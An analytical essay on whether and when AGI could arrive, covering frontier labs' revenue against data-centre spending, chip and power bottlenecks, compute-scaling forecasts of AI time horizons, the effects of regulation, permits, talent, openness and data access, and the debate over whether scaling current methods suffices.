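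### Whether AI earns enough to pay for it

Suppose that 80% of the $740 billion buys equipment that lasts four years and the rest buys buildings that last 15. The owners would then have to earn about $158 billion a year just to replace what that single year of spending bought, before paying for electricity, staff or interest.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. The comparison with capital spending is rough, because not all of that spending is for AI and the hyperscalers also use their chips for advertising and other cloud customers. But it suggests that frontier AI sales are still too small to pay for the construction boom by themselves.

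OpenAI's growth is expensive. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% from the second quarter to the third, to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and is not the same as the cash the company used up.

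OpenAI's loss is shrinking relative to its revenue. It lost $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. If its costs stayed the same, it would break even once revenue had roughly doubled. Revenue had almost tripled in the previous year, but OpenAI's spending on compute is also tripling every year, and it has cut prices sharply to win customers.

Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. Dina points out that part of its lead in revenue comes from accounting. When a cloud company resells their models, Anthropic counts the whole sale, whereas OpenAI sometimes counts only the part it keeps. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in the previous year, 2025, Anthropic had expenses of $9.7 billion and revenue of $4.5 billion. A frontier developer can therefore come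 close to breaking even while its compute bill grows fourfold a year, if its revenue grows even faster.

It is hard to say how long such growth can last. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144% the quarter before. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

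### What would make investors stop

Lenders care mainly about whether the borrower can repay and what they could sell if it can't. An AI chip is poor security for a long loan because it loses much of its value within a few years. A bank that finances a data centre therefore depends on the tenant's rent, and the tenant may be a company that loses billions every quarter. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, its landlords would have to find other customers quickly.

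In 2026 they could probably have found some. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending. Epoch AI found in May that renting an AI chip cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. Lenders would have much more reason to worry if rents fell while new data centres were still opening. Rents could fall if people used AI less than companies expect, or if better methods made it possible to do the same work on far fewer chips and demand did not grow enough to use the rest.

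Small changes in revenue have a large effect on a data centre's value, since most costs are fixed once the chips are in place. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue makes a data centre 8.5% more valuable. Owners would lose heavily from a similar fall in revenue.

Shareholders can be patient with companies that have other sources of profit, but only up to a point. At the end of October, fears about AI spending helped wipe $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies that includes many technology firms. A lower share price makes selling new shares and paying staff in shares more expensive, and it puts pressure on executives to cut their plans, though it doesn't directly reduce a company's cash.

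OpenAI is more exposed because it needs new outside funding. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that it was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that price, investors are paying for many years of growth. A few disappointing quarters, or a cheaper rival with an equally good model, could make the next round much harder to raise. That would also hurt the companies that build OpenAI's data centres, because they earn income from its rent.

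A loss of confidence would slow the growth of compute long before it reduced the amount in use. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and added 60 of them this year. The table compares three spending paths and assumes no old chips are retired. In the first, additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have since 2024. In the other two, a dollar buys 30% more compute each year.

| Spending | Compute after one year | After two years | After three years |
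|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising as it has since 2024 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| Stays at this year's level | 178 | 279 | 411 |
| Halves, then stays there | 139 | 190 | 256 |

If companies halved their spending, they would still have more than twice as much compute in three years as they do today, but only about a sixth of what the current trend would give them. If AGI needs as much compute as the trend would give, it would be delayed, but companies could still reach that amount later.

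### What money cannot buy quickly

Some suppliers can't deliver faster, however much a customer offers. An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of very fast memory. A factory joins them in a delicate process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Only a few companies do this work at scale, and they need years to build new factories. Expanding is also risky, because they would be left with idle factories if demand for AI fell.

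Epoch AI adds up the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter and reports that this total doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came out and companies rushed to copy ChatGPT, the total grew about sixfold. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but this could be due to chance or to a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

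Companies are also getting more from each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A chip shortage therefore limits the use of AI less than sales figures alone suggest.

Electricity is harder to obtain quickly than to afford. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of 500 systems, found that the cost and power needs of AI supercomputers both doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts. If both figures kept doubling every year until March 2030, the leading system would cost about $220 billion and need almost 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten nuclear power plants. Greater London uses a little under 4 gigawatts on average.

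American grids were not built for customers of this size. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that new power sources took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007. In North America, large transformers, which change the voltage of the current, take more than two years to be delivered, and sometimes five. Many companies instead generate power by burning gas on site. That works for a few hundred megawatts, but GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold all it can produce through 2028.

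China, by contrast, is short of chips rather than electricity. It generates almost two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, more than enough to run every chip it can plausibly make. Extra money for power stations would therefore do little for Chinese developers, whereas American developers would benefit a great deal from faster connections to the grid. Both shortages delay new computing capacity, but neither limits it permanently.

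### How much room frontier developers have left

Frontier developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta) together used less than half at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic at least a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Companies around the world had bought about 20 million, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running.

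The figures for Google and Meta are much less certain. Together they own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they use much of it for their other products and, in Google's case, for cloud customers. Google's laboratory may therefore have no more compute than OpenAI, even though Google owns about three times as much as OpenAI rents. This weakens the earlier comparison between Google's large stock of chips and its failure to lead.

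OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing quickly for a while by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. If they start with 20% between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. They could then grow no faster than the world's supply.

For compute to keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Three doublings from $1 trillion make $8 trillion, nearly 8% of what the world currently produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Otherwise, it expects compute to grow more slowly, but it sees no reason for progress to stop abruptly, since companies could still develop new models with the chips they have.

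### What slower growth would do to AI's abilities

In 2025 Whitfill and colleagues tried to calculate how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons. They assume that a model's horizon depends on effective compute, and that better methods depend on research compute but not on labour:

h = k × (A × C)^γ

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

Here h is the time horizon, A algorithmic efficiency, C training compute, R research compute and k a constant. The exponent γ is the percentage by which h rises when effective compute rises by 1%. λ measures how much research compute speeds up the discovery of better methods, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and research compute both grow at a rate g, the two equations combine into

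growth of h = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a quantity that doubles every year grows half as fast as one that quadruples. If g halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

The researchers estimate γ at about 0.454 and use 0.95 for λ/β in one of their checks. With these values, if compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubled each year, the horizon would take 13.6 months to double. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, as it does by the third year in the example with constant spending, the horizon would take almost two years to double.

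Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending plans up to 2030. Under those plans, its compute keeps growing at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

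The researchers checked part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose methods stay the same while the compute varies. On a logarithmic chart, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, as the formula requires, though it flattened a little at the top. If that flattening is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon at 50% success coming seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute would still slow the horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

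METR's later measurements show faster progress than the forecast. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from one hour in March 2025, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026 and a work week in the spring of 2028. Instead, it had reached about a work week by November 2026 and was doubling every 3.6 months. For the formula to produce that rate, compute would have to grow about 15-fold a year, but spending on compute was tripling at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. METR changed its tasks in between and mostly estimated how long the new ones would take humans, but those estimates would have to be badly wrong to explain a fivefold gap.

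The most likely explanation is that progress no longer depends on compute in the way Whitfill and colleagues assumed. Reinforcement learning made better use of existing compute, and AI agents began to do research work. They had warned that their model would stop being accurate if AI could speed up its own development without more chips. METR's figures show that g alone is not enough to predict progress, but they do not prove that AI has sped up its own development in this way, because research compute also grew.

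The predicted delays are still untested because the slowdown has not happened, and it may happen too late to delay some of the forecast milestones. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before OpenAI's planned growth slows. A slowdown would matter more for later milestones and for making AI reliable enough to work without supervision.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

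Investors can also keep paying for years without getting what they wanted. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would converse with people, translate between languages and reason like experts. The project's engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They designed special machines whose many processors did this in parallel.

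The government paid for the full ten years, spending more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million. The engineers built working machines with hundreds of processors, developed a programming language for them, and trained many young researchers. But the machines could not converse or reason as planned, and few companies wanted them. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that the special hardware no longer offered much advantage.

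The project shows that sustained funding is not sufficient. The ministry had committed to one approach before anyone knew whether it would work, and steady money made it easy to continue. American companies are also investing heavily in one family of methods, but they get much faster feedback because they release new models every few months, see whether customers will pay for them, and compete with rivals who try different things.

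A single failure from the 1980s can't show whether today's spending will succeed. The project was far smaller, and even after allowing for inflation, its whole cost equals about eight days of OpenAI's adjusted losses in the third quarter. It is also unclear how much of the failure was due to logic programming and how much to a lack of compute. Computers learned to converse and translate well some three decades later, using neural networks and vastly more computation, so the Japanese engineers may have lacked both the right method and the chips to run it.

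## Whether regulation, permits, talent and openness make a difference

The "innovation-friendly conditions" that governments and companies ask for include at least five things that could each affect progress: light rules on AI models, quick permits for data centres and power lines, freedom to hire researchers from abroad, open publication of methods and models, and access to data. Rules on models can delay a product or deter investors, while permits determine when new chips can start running. Immigration law and pay affect who does research and where. Publication affects how many people can build on a discovery, and data law limits what a model can be trained on.

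### Rules on AI models

Nobody has measured how a law changed the abilities of frontier models. The best causal evidence is indirect and comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which authorities began to enforce in May 2018. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, collected data on 97,717 investments in young companies in the EU and the United States between 2014 and 2019. They compared how investment changed in the two regions over the same months, assuming that without the law both would have followed parallel paths, as they did before 2016.

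After May 2018, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to the comparison group, and the amount invested in them fell by 13.2%. Deals led by European investors fell by 13%, but that estimate is less certain. American-led deals fell by about 25% for companies that depend on data and by about 15% for other companies. The drop in deals with American investors shrank from as much as 26% in the first ten months to about 15% at the end of 2019, perhaps because Americans increasingly invested alongside European partners who knew the law.

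Earlier work by some of the same economists supports the same conclusion. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found fewer and smaller deals in Europe. A Data Catalyst (DCI) press release on their early results, *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*, put the losses at 26.1% of monthly deals and 33.8% of the average amount per deal. Data Catalyst also supported two of the four economists who wrote the 2025 paper.

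The loss is small by the standards of AI spending. Jia and colleagues estimate that Europe missed more than $1.58 billion a year in deals with American investors, less than Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend on an average day in 2026. Much of the money also seems to have been invested elsewhere. A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows American investors making about 350 deals a month at home after the law took effect, up from 200 in 2014, while their European deals fell from about 80 to 50. A comparison between two regions can count such a move twice. If each region has 100 deals and 10 move from Europe to America, Europe falls by 18% relative to America (90/110), although the total number of deals is unchanged.

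Research on the EU's AI Act itself is newer and weaker. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) counted applications to the European Patent Office for core AI techniques. In 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, applications from the EU were 98% above their 2016–20 average, while those from the United States were 79% above theirs. But this is only one year of data, and most of the inventions predate the proposal. The paper also used American, British, South Korean and Swiss data to build a "synthetic EU" and estimate what would have happened without the proposal. The real EU did slightly better than the synthetic one, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because the EU's result ranked only seventh of twelve when the paper repeated the exercise for eleven places that had not proposed such a law.

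Tomić and Dragičević also attribute only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation, and far more to Europe's fragmented capital markets, its mix of industries and its lower public research budgets. This suggests that EU regulation is not to blame for every European weakness, but their measure of regulation is an index of general barriers to competition, so it does not capture privacy or AI law well.

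*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined device approvals, patents and venture funding in healthcare over six years. It found no lasting, statistically significant change after the EU announced the Act in April 2021, except for a difference in averages in one of its data sources. But among more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded across all years from 2005 to 2023, the number founded in the EU fell relative to the number founded in America after the announcement. ChatGPT was also released in that period and set off an investment boom centred on California, so the gap might have widened even without the Act.

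Companies report larger effects. TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites a survey by an app developers' trade group in which 58% of developers in the EU and Britain said regulation had delayed their launches. It also notes that a three-person start-up with a tool for screening job applicants faces the same duties as a company with 10,000 staff, at a six-figure cost. Such duties hurt small firms more, though a trade group's members have a reason to stress the cost.

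### The EU's delay and China's filing system

Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the safety components of products. The stated reason is that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready.

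The delay has little to do with AGI. The high-risk duties depend on what a system is used for, so a laboratory can train a frontier model without meeting them. Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. The delay mainly helps European companies that want to sell or use AI in sensitive areas, though it is too recent for anyone to have measured the effect.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It also finds that Europe has only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, more expensive electricity than the United States, a small share of AI funding and few of the top researchers. Because these disadvantages could also explain Europe's lag, the lag is poor evidence about the effect of its rules.

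China is a better test of whether a country needs light rules, because its developers are close to the frontier and must satisfy a regulator before they launch. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by Chinese lawyers (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), describes a "dual filing" requirement. A company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and its generative AI service with the regulator's provincial office. The company also assesses the model's security, partly by testing how it answers politically sensitive questions. The requirement covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

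The regulator has handled a growing number of cases. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 446 services that completed the process in 2025, compared with 302 before that year. By the end of February 2026, the total was 796. In Beijing, officials now guide companies one by one and have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly review, reports that the regulator also acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign.

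A two-month wait is a noticeable share of the four to nine months by which Chinese models trail American ones. But a laboratory can keep training its next model while officials examine the current one, so the wait delays the launch more than the research. The shortage of chips is also a far more obvious handicap for Chinese developers. Their record therefore rules out the strong claim that near-frontier AI requires light regulation, although the filing system may still slow them down.

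American developers now face some rules too, though lighter ones. In 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, with a safety law for frontier models. Its law also requires outside audits from 2028. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, OpenAI endorsed the law after opposing similar efforts. California's law took effect in January 2026, and progress at the leading laboratories sped up that year. The laws may still have slowed the laboratories a little, but any effect was too small to stand out.

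### The case that clear rules help

Some researchers think good rules increase investment. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, reviewed the research and found that regulation itself has mixed effects, but uncertainty about future rules is consistently harmful. A company that can't easily reverse an investment has good reason to wait until the law is settled. In medical technology, the first device of a new kind takes about a third longer to get through American approval than the devices that follow it, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance.

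Soares (2026) studied how the EU's law on crypto-assets, which replaced differing national rules, affected venture funding. The law raised quarterly funding for European cryptocurrency exchanges and other centralised crypto start-ups by 7 to 9% compared with similar companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. Funding rose by 14 to 17% for mature companies but did not change significantly for very young ones.

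This study deserves the same scrutiny as those on the GDPR. American regulators were suing large crypto companies during part of the period, which could have made Europe attractive regardless of its own law. The benefit also went to established firms, which fits the worry that rules favour companies that can afford lawyers. Neither crypto exchanges nor medical device makers are much like a frontier laboratory, which has raised tens of billions of dollars while the law was unsettled.

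Other supporters of the AI Act make stronger claims but don't measure the effect. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that applying the Act and reforming Europe's capital markets would together reduce dependence on American companies, and that postponing the Act weakens the EU. By contrast, the Council of the EU says in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* that the amended law provides greater legal certainty. Both views may be partly right, because postponement gives companies more time to prepare but also shows those that had already prepared that EU deadlines may change again.

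Trust could matter more for adoption than for invention. A hospital may be more willing to buy a diagnostic system that an independent body has checked, and its payments help finance the next model. That would bring AGI sooner only if European customers provided enough of a laboratory's income to change its budget.

### Permits for data centres and power lines

Permits directly affect compute, because chips are useless without a building and electricity. The building times given earlier, such as 30 months for an American data centre with power from the grid, are counted from official approval, so they exclude the time spent getting it.

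Power lines can take far longer. The developers of SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, began seeking federal approval in the 2000s and started full construction in 2023. The White House's environmental council found that full environmental reviews took an average of 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018. Congress set a two-year limit in 2023, but a project may also need approval from several states and hundreds of landowners, and opponents can sue. Data centres on private land usually don't need a federal review, but the lines that supply them may.

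Local opposition has become a second obstacle. Dorsey and Wagoner (2026), in *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms*, count at least 54 local moratoriums on new data centres and bills for statewide moratoriums in 12 states. They cite a March poll in which 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community, and a Bloomberg report that half of planned data centres were delayed or cancelled at the beginning of 2026.

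Permits do not account for all of that. The Bloomberg report is about America's reliance on imported Chinese electrical equipment, and Dorsey and Wagoner also mention tax changes and slow grid connections. A local ban may also just move a project elsewhere. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and Dorsey and Wagoner, who oppose the bans, expect developers to go to states such as Texas and Florida. Moving delays a project, but its chips are still put to use.

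A rough calculation suggests that even widespread delays would put the world's AI compute about three months behind schedule. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and would normally have 250 a year later. If 72% of the new units are American and half of those are a year late, the world has 196 units instead. At the normal rate of growth, it would take about three more months to reach 250. The gap stays at three months if the same thing happens every year, and it shrinks if companies build elsewhere. Permits would matter much more to a country that lost those projects for good, or to a company whose rivals had already secured their sites.

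Politicians of both American parties want faster approvals. In October 2026, former officials from the Obama, Biden and Trump administrations warned that the country could lose a technological race with China without a sweeping energy-permitting law, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Risks Losing Tech Race Without Energy Push* (2026). They complained mainly about power lines and other energy infrastructure, where the delays are longest. UK Parliament's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) sets out narrower plans for Britain, which would give data centres in chosen areas priority for grid connections and let developers build their own high-voltage equipment. Nobody has yet published a comparison of building times inside and outside those zones.

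### Where researchers train and work

The American think tank MacroPolo has made the best-known count of where AI researchers come from and where they go. It treated researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as roughly the top fifth of the field, and recorded where they took their first degree and where they worked.

| Share of top researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
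| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

The United States therefore employed more than twice as many of these researchers as it had educated, and much of its strength came from immigrants. Six of the eight people who invented the Transformer at Google were born outside the country. But China was keeping more of its graduates. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. A country that trains enough researchers can thus get close to the frontier with mostly home-grown staff.

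These figures are already old, and they miss people whose employers no longer let them publish, including many at the leading laboratories. Patents are even less suitable for tracking where researchers move. Tomić and Dragičević found more American inventors on European companies' AI patents than European inventors on American companies' patents, and concluded that talent flows from the United States to the EU. But they sorted inventors by where they lived. A French researcher who had moved to California would count as American, so their data can't show whether Europe is losing researchers to the United States.

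Immigration rules seem to affect where research is done more than how much is done. The economist Britta Glennon found that when American multinationals could not get enough H-1B visas, the main permit for skilled foreign workers, they hired more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas. A company that pays a researcher millions of dollars can afford this, but a university or a small start-up may not be able to.

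Some research would still be lost if people ended up in places with few chips. If restrictions cut the leading laboratories' research labour by 10%, Greenblatt's formula implies that better methods would arrive about 6% more slowly (0.9^0.55 ≈ 0.94). This loss should shrink as AI agents take over more of the work.

High pay can move researchers between companies quickly, but it doesn't guarantee results. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few people packages worth $100 million or more, yet it had no leading model in late 2026. Experienced people are valuable to their employers, but nobody has measured how much a country's share of them changes the pace of AI.

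### Open publication and open-weight models

Closed laboratories owe much of their technology to published research. Academics in Montreal described the attention mechanism, which lets a model pick out the relevant parts of a text, in 2014. Google built the Transformer on it and published the design in 2017, and OpenAI used that design the following year for its first GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") model. A Stanford team published FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention on a chip, in 2022. Barnett could estimate the cost of 36 innovations because the researchers who made them had published their experiments.

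The leaders have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's size, training data and much of its design. OpenAI withheld all of these from its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

So far, secrecy has not delayed competitors for long. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, which it released in September 2024, but four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model and explained its method. Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models behind the leading models at roughly a year in late 2024 and about four months in 2026, though it measured the two lags differently. Distillation, researchers who change jobs and Chinese publications may have made up for what American companies stopped sharing. The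 lag might be even shorter if the leading companies published everything.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), a study by Heidi Williams, gives a better idea of how much secrecy can reduce research. Williams examined human genes that the company Celera had sequenced first. Celera restricted their use until the public Human Genome Project sequenced them again, at most two years later. Williams found 20 to 30% less follow-up research and product development on these genes than on similar ones that had always been public, and the gap lasted after the restrictions ended. AI laboratories do much more of their own follow-up work than Celera did, so the loss in AI may be smaller.

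Open-weight models also affect who can take part. A university that cannot afford a large pretraining run can download a finished model and try new ways to train it further. Qureshi (2024) predicted in *Compounding Intelligence* that closed models would pull ahead unless a large technology company gave away the parameters of its best models. Several Chinese companies did so, with official encouragement. China's State Council (2025) wants universities to count contributions to open-source projects towards students' degrees and professors' careers.

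Openness could speed up progress toward AGI while making it harder for any one developer to stay ahead. A government that mainly wants its own companies to win may therefore prefer secrecy, even if secrecy slows the whole field.

### Access to data

Much of the material used to train models belongs to someone, and owners have begun to object. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined the websites in C4, a widely used collection of training text. By 2024, sites that supplied about 5% of the text had told AI crawlers not to collect any of their content, most of them within a year. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28%.

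Researchers can measure the effect of such restrictions directly. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without data from sites that had opted out. The models trained without those sites had almost the same general knowledge, though leaving out large publishers reduced their ability in biomedicine. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) provides a stricter test, using only text in the public domain or under open licences. Its models, with 7 billion parameters, did about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama models of the same size, which were trained with a similar amount of compute.

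These results are evidence against OpenAI's 2025 warning that the race would effectively be over without the right to train on copyrighted works. However, the models were tiny compared with frontier models, and losing rare sources may hurt larger models more. The experiments also leave out private data, such as records of how professionals do their jobs, which may become more important for training agents.

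Courts have so far mostly changed the price of data. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. That would have ruined most start-ups, but it equals roughly eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Expensive licences may therefore help companies that are already large.

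Data law can also shift where companies train and release models. Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts for about a year after Irish regulators objected in 2024, but it trained on other people's posts in the meantime. Permissive law isn't enough to attract frontier laboratories. Japan has let developers train on copyrighted works with few restrictions since 2019 but has produced no frontier model.

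### How the five conditions compare

The conditions below are ranked by how strong the evidence is that they change the pace of AI progress at all, not by how often companies complain about them.

| Rank | Condition | State of the evidence | What it mostly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permits | A direct link to when chips start work, though permit delays are hard to separate from equipment shortages | Where and when |
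| 2 | Openness | A long record of laboratories using each other's methods, and a good causal study from genetics | When and by whom, possibly whether |
| 3 | Talent | Good data on where researchers go, little on what their moves do to progress | Where, and slightly when |
| 4 | Access to data | Controlled experiments, but only on small models, and mostly with small effects | Where and at what cost |
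| 5 | Rules on models | Careful studies of investment and patents, with conflicting results and none on models' abilities | Where, and when a product is released |

Openness is the most likely of the five factors to determine whether AGI is reached, but only if current methods are missing an important idea. The more people who know the state of the art and have models to experiment on, the better the chance that one of them finds it. If current methods are enough, openness, like the other factors, affects only when AGI is reached and how many developers reach it.

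Rules could also determine whether AGI is built, if they were far stricter than any that researchers have studied. Qureshi argues that attempts to curb AI would be futile, because chips and open models would keep improving and other countries would carry on. This is plausible for a single small country but less so for the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute and whose laboratories' methods others copy. A strict American limit would probably slow those others too, at least for a while. To prevent AGI altogether, though, governments would have to enforce a limit almost everywhere and keep lowering it as better methods reduced the compute required.

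## Whether current methods could reach AGI given enough of everything

A developer with all the chips, money, researchers and permits it wanted would reach AGI only if the methods of late 2026 can get there with enough scale, or if its researchers found whatever those methods lack.

People who disagree about whether current methods could reach AGI often define "current methods" differently. The narrow definition covers bigger versions of today's models, whose parameters stop changing once training ends. The broad one also includes additions that many laboratories are already working on, such as better memory. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that methods in the narrow sense will not reach human-level AGI. They say these methods lack near-unlimited context (the material a model can take into account at once), working memory, continual learning from experience,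 and sound decisions in interactive environments. They expect some of these additions to be necessary but regard them as an evolution of the current approach. A researcher can therefore think that something is missing and still expect AGI from systems much like today's.

### The case for scale

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the historical case in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), concluding from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method with far more computation overtakes it.

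Sutton's examples include chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people play. Go followed about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built around knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan their projects as if the amount available were fixed. People who believe in scale apply the same reasoning to AGI and expect general learning methods and more compute to produce abilities that now seem to need a special design.

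Genewein and colleagues give a more theoretical version of the argument. Learning can be seen as a search through possible explanations of the data, and planning as a search through possible futures. If search is central to intelligence, more compute allows more search and so more intelligence. But they add that brute force fails on almost every realistic problem, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

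Chess shows how large the difference is. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead for each side means examining about 1,225 (35 × 35) times as many positions, and a thousandfold increase in compute would not quite be enough. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. It had learned which moves were worth examining by playing against itself. That learning took a great deal of compute, so AlphaZero also supports Sutton's argument, but researchers first had to find a method that could turn compute into good judgement.

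Sutton chose fields in which researchers eventually found such a method. His history is a good reason to bet on general methods over hand-built ones, but it doesn't show that any particular general method will reach AGI. He doubts that language models will. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. On this view, training on human text is a way of building in human knowledge, and systems that learn from experience will overtake those that depend on it. According to Genewein and colleagues, training after pretraining has started to match or exceed pretraining in compute. Much of that later training is practice on tasks, so the objection is weaker than it was.

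They also ask whether scaling can continue for long enough. A method that would work with a thousand times more compute and data is little help to a developer who can get only ten times more. For the step from AGI to superintelligence, they think this question may matter more than whether scaling is sufficient, because millions of fast copies of a human-level system would be hard to describe as less than superintelligent. For the step to AGI, both questions are open. They cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. Simulations and model-generated data could replace it, but training today's systems on their own output can make them worse.

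### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found the start-up AMI Labs, thinks language models lack a model of the physical world. In an April lecture described by Brown University (2026), he said that a system with a "world model" could predict the result of an action and use the prediction to plan. According to Smith (2025), his systems should also have persistent memory. LeCun called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". AMI Labs had raised over $1 billion for the alternative, so he has a financial interest in the argument.

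LeCun supports his view with a calculation reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. That is up to roughly 100 terabytes, nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the eyes, which comes to about 115 terabytes, as much data as the largest models have read.

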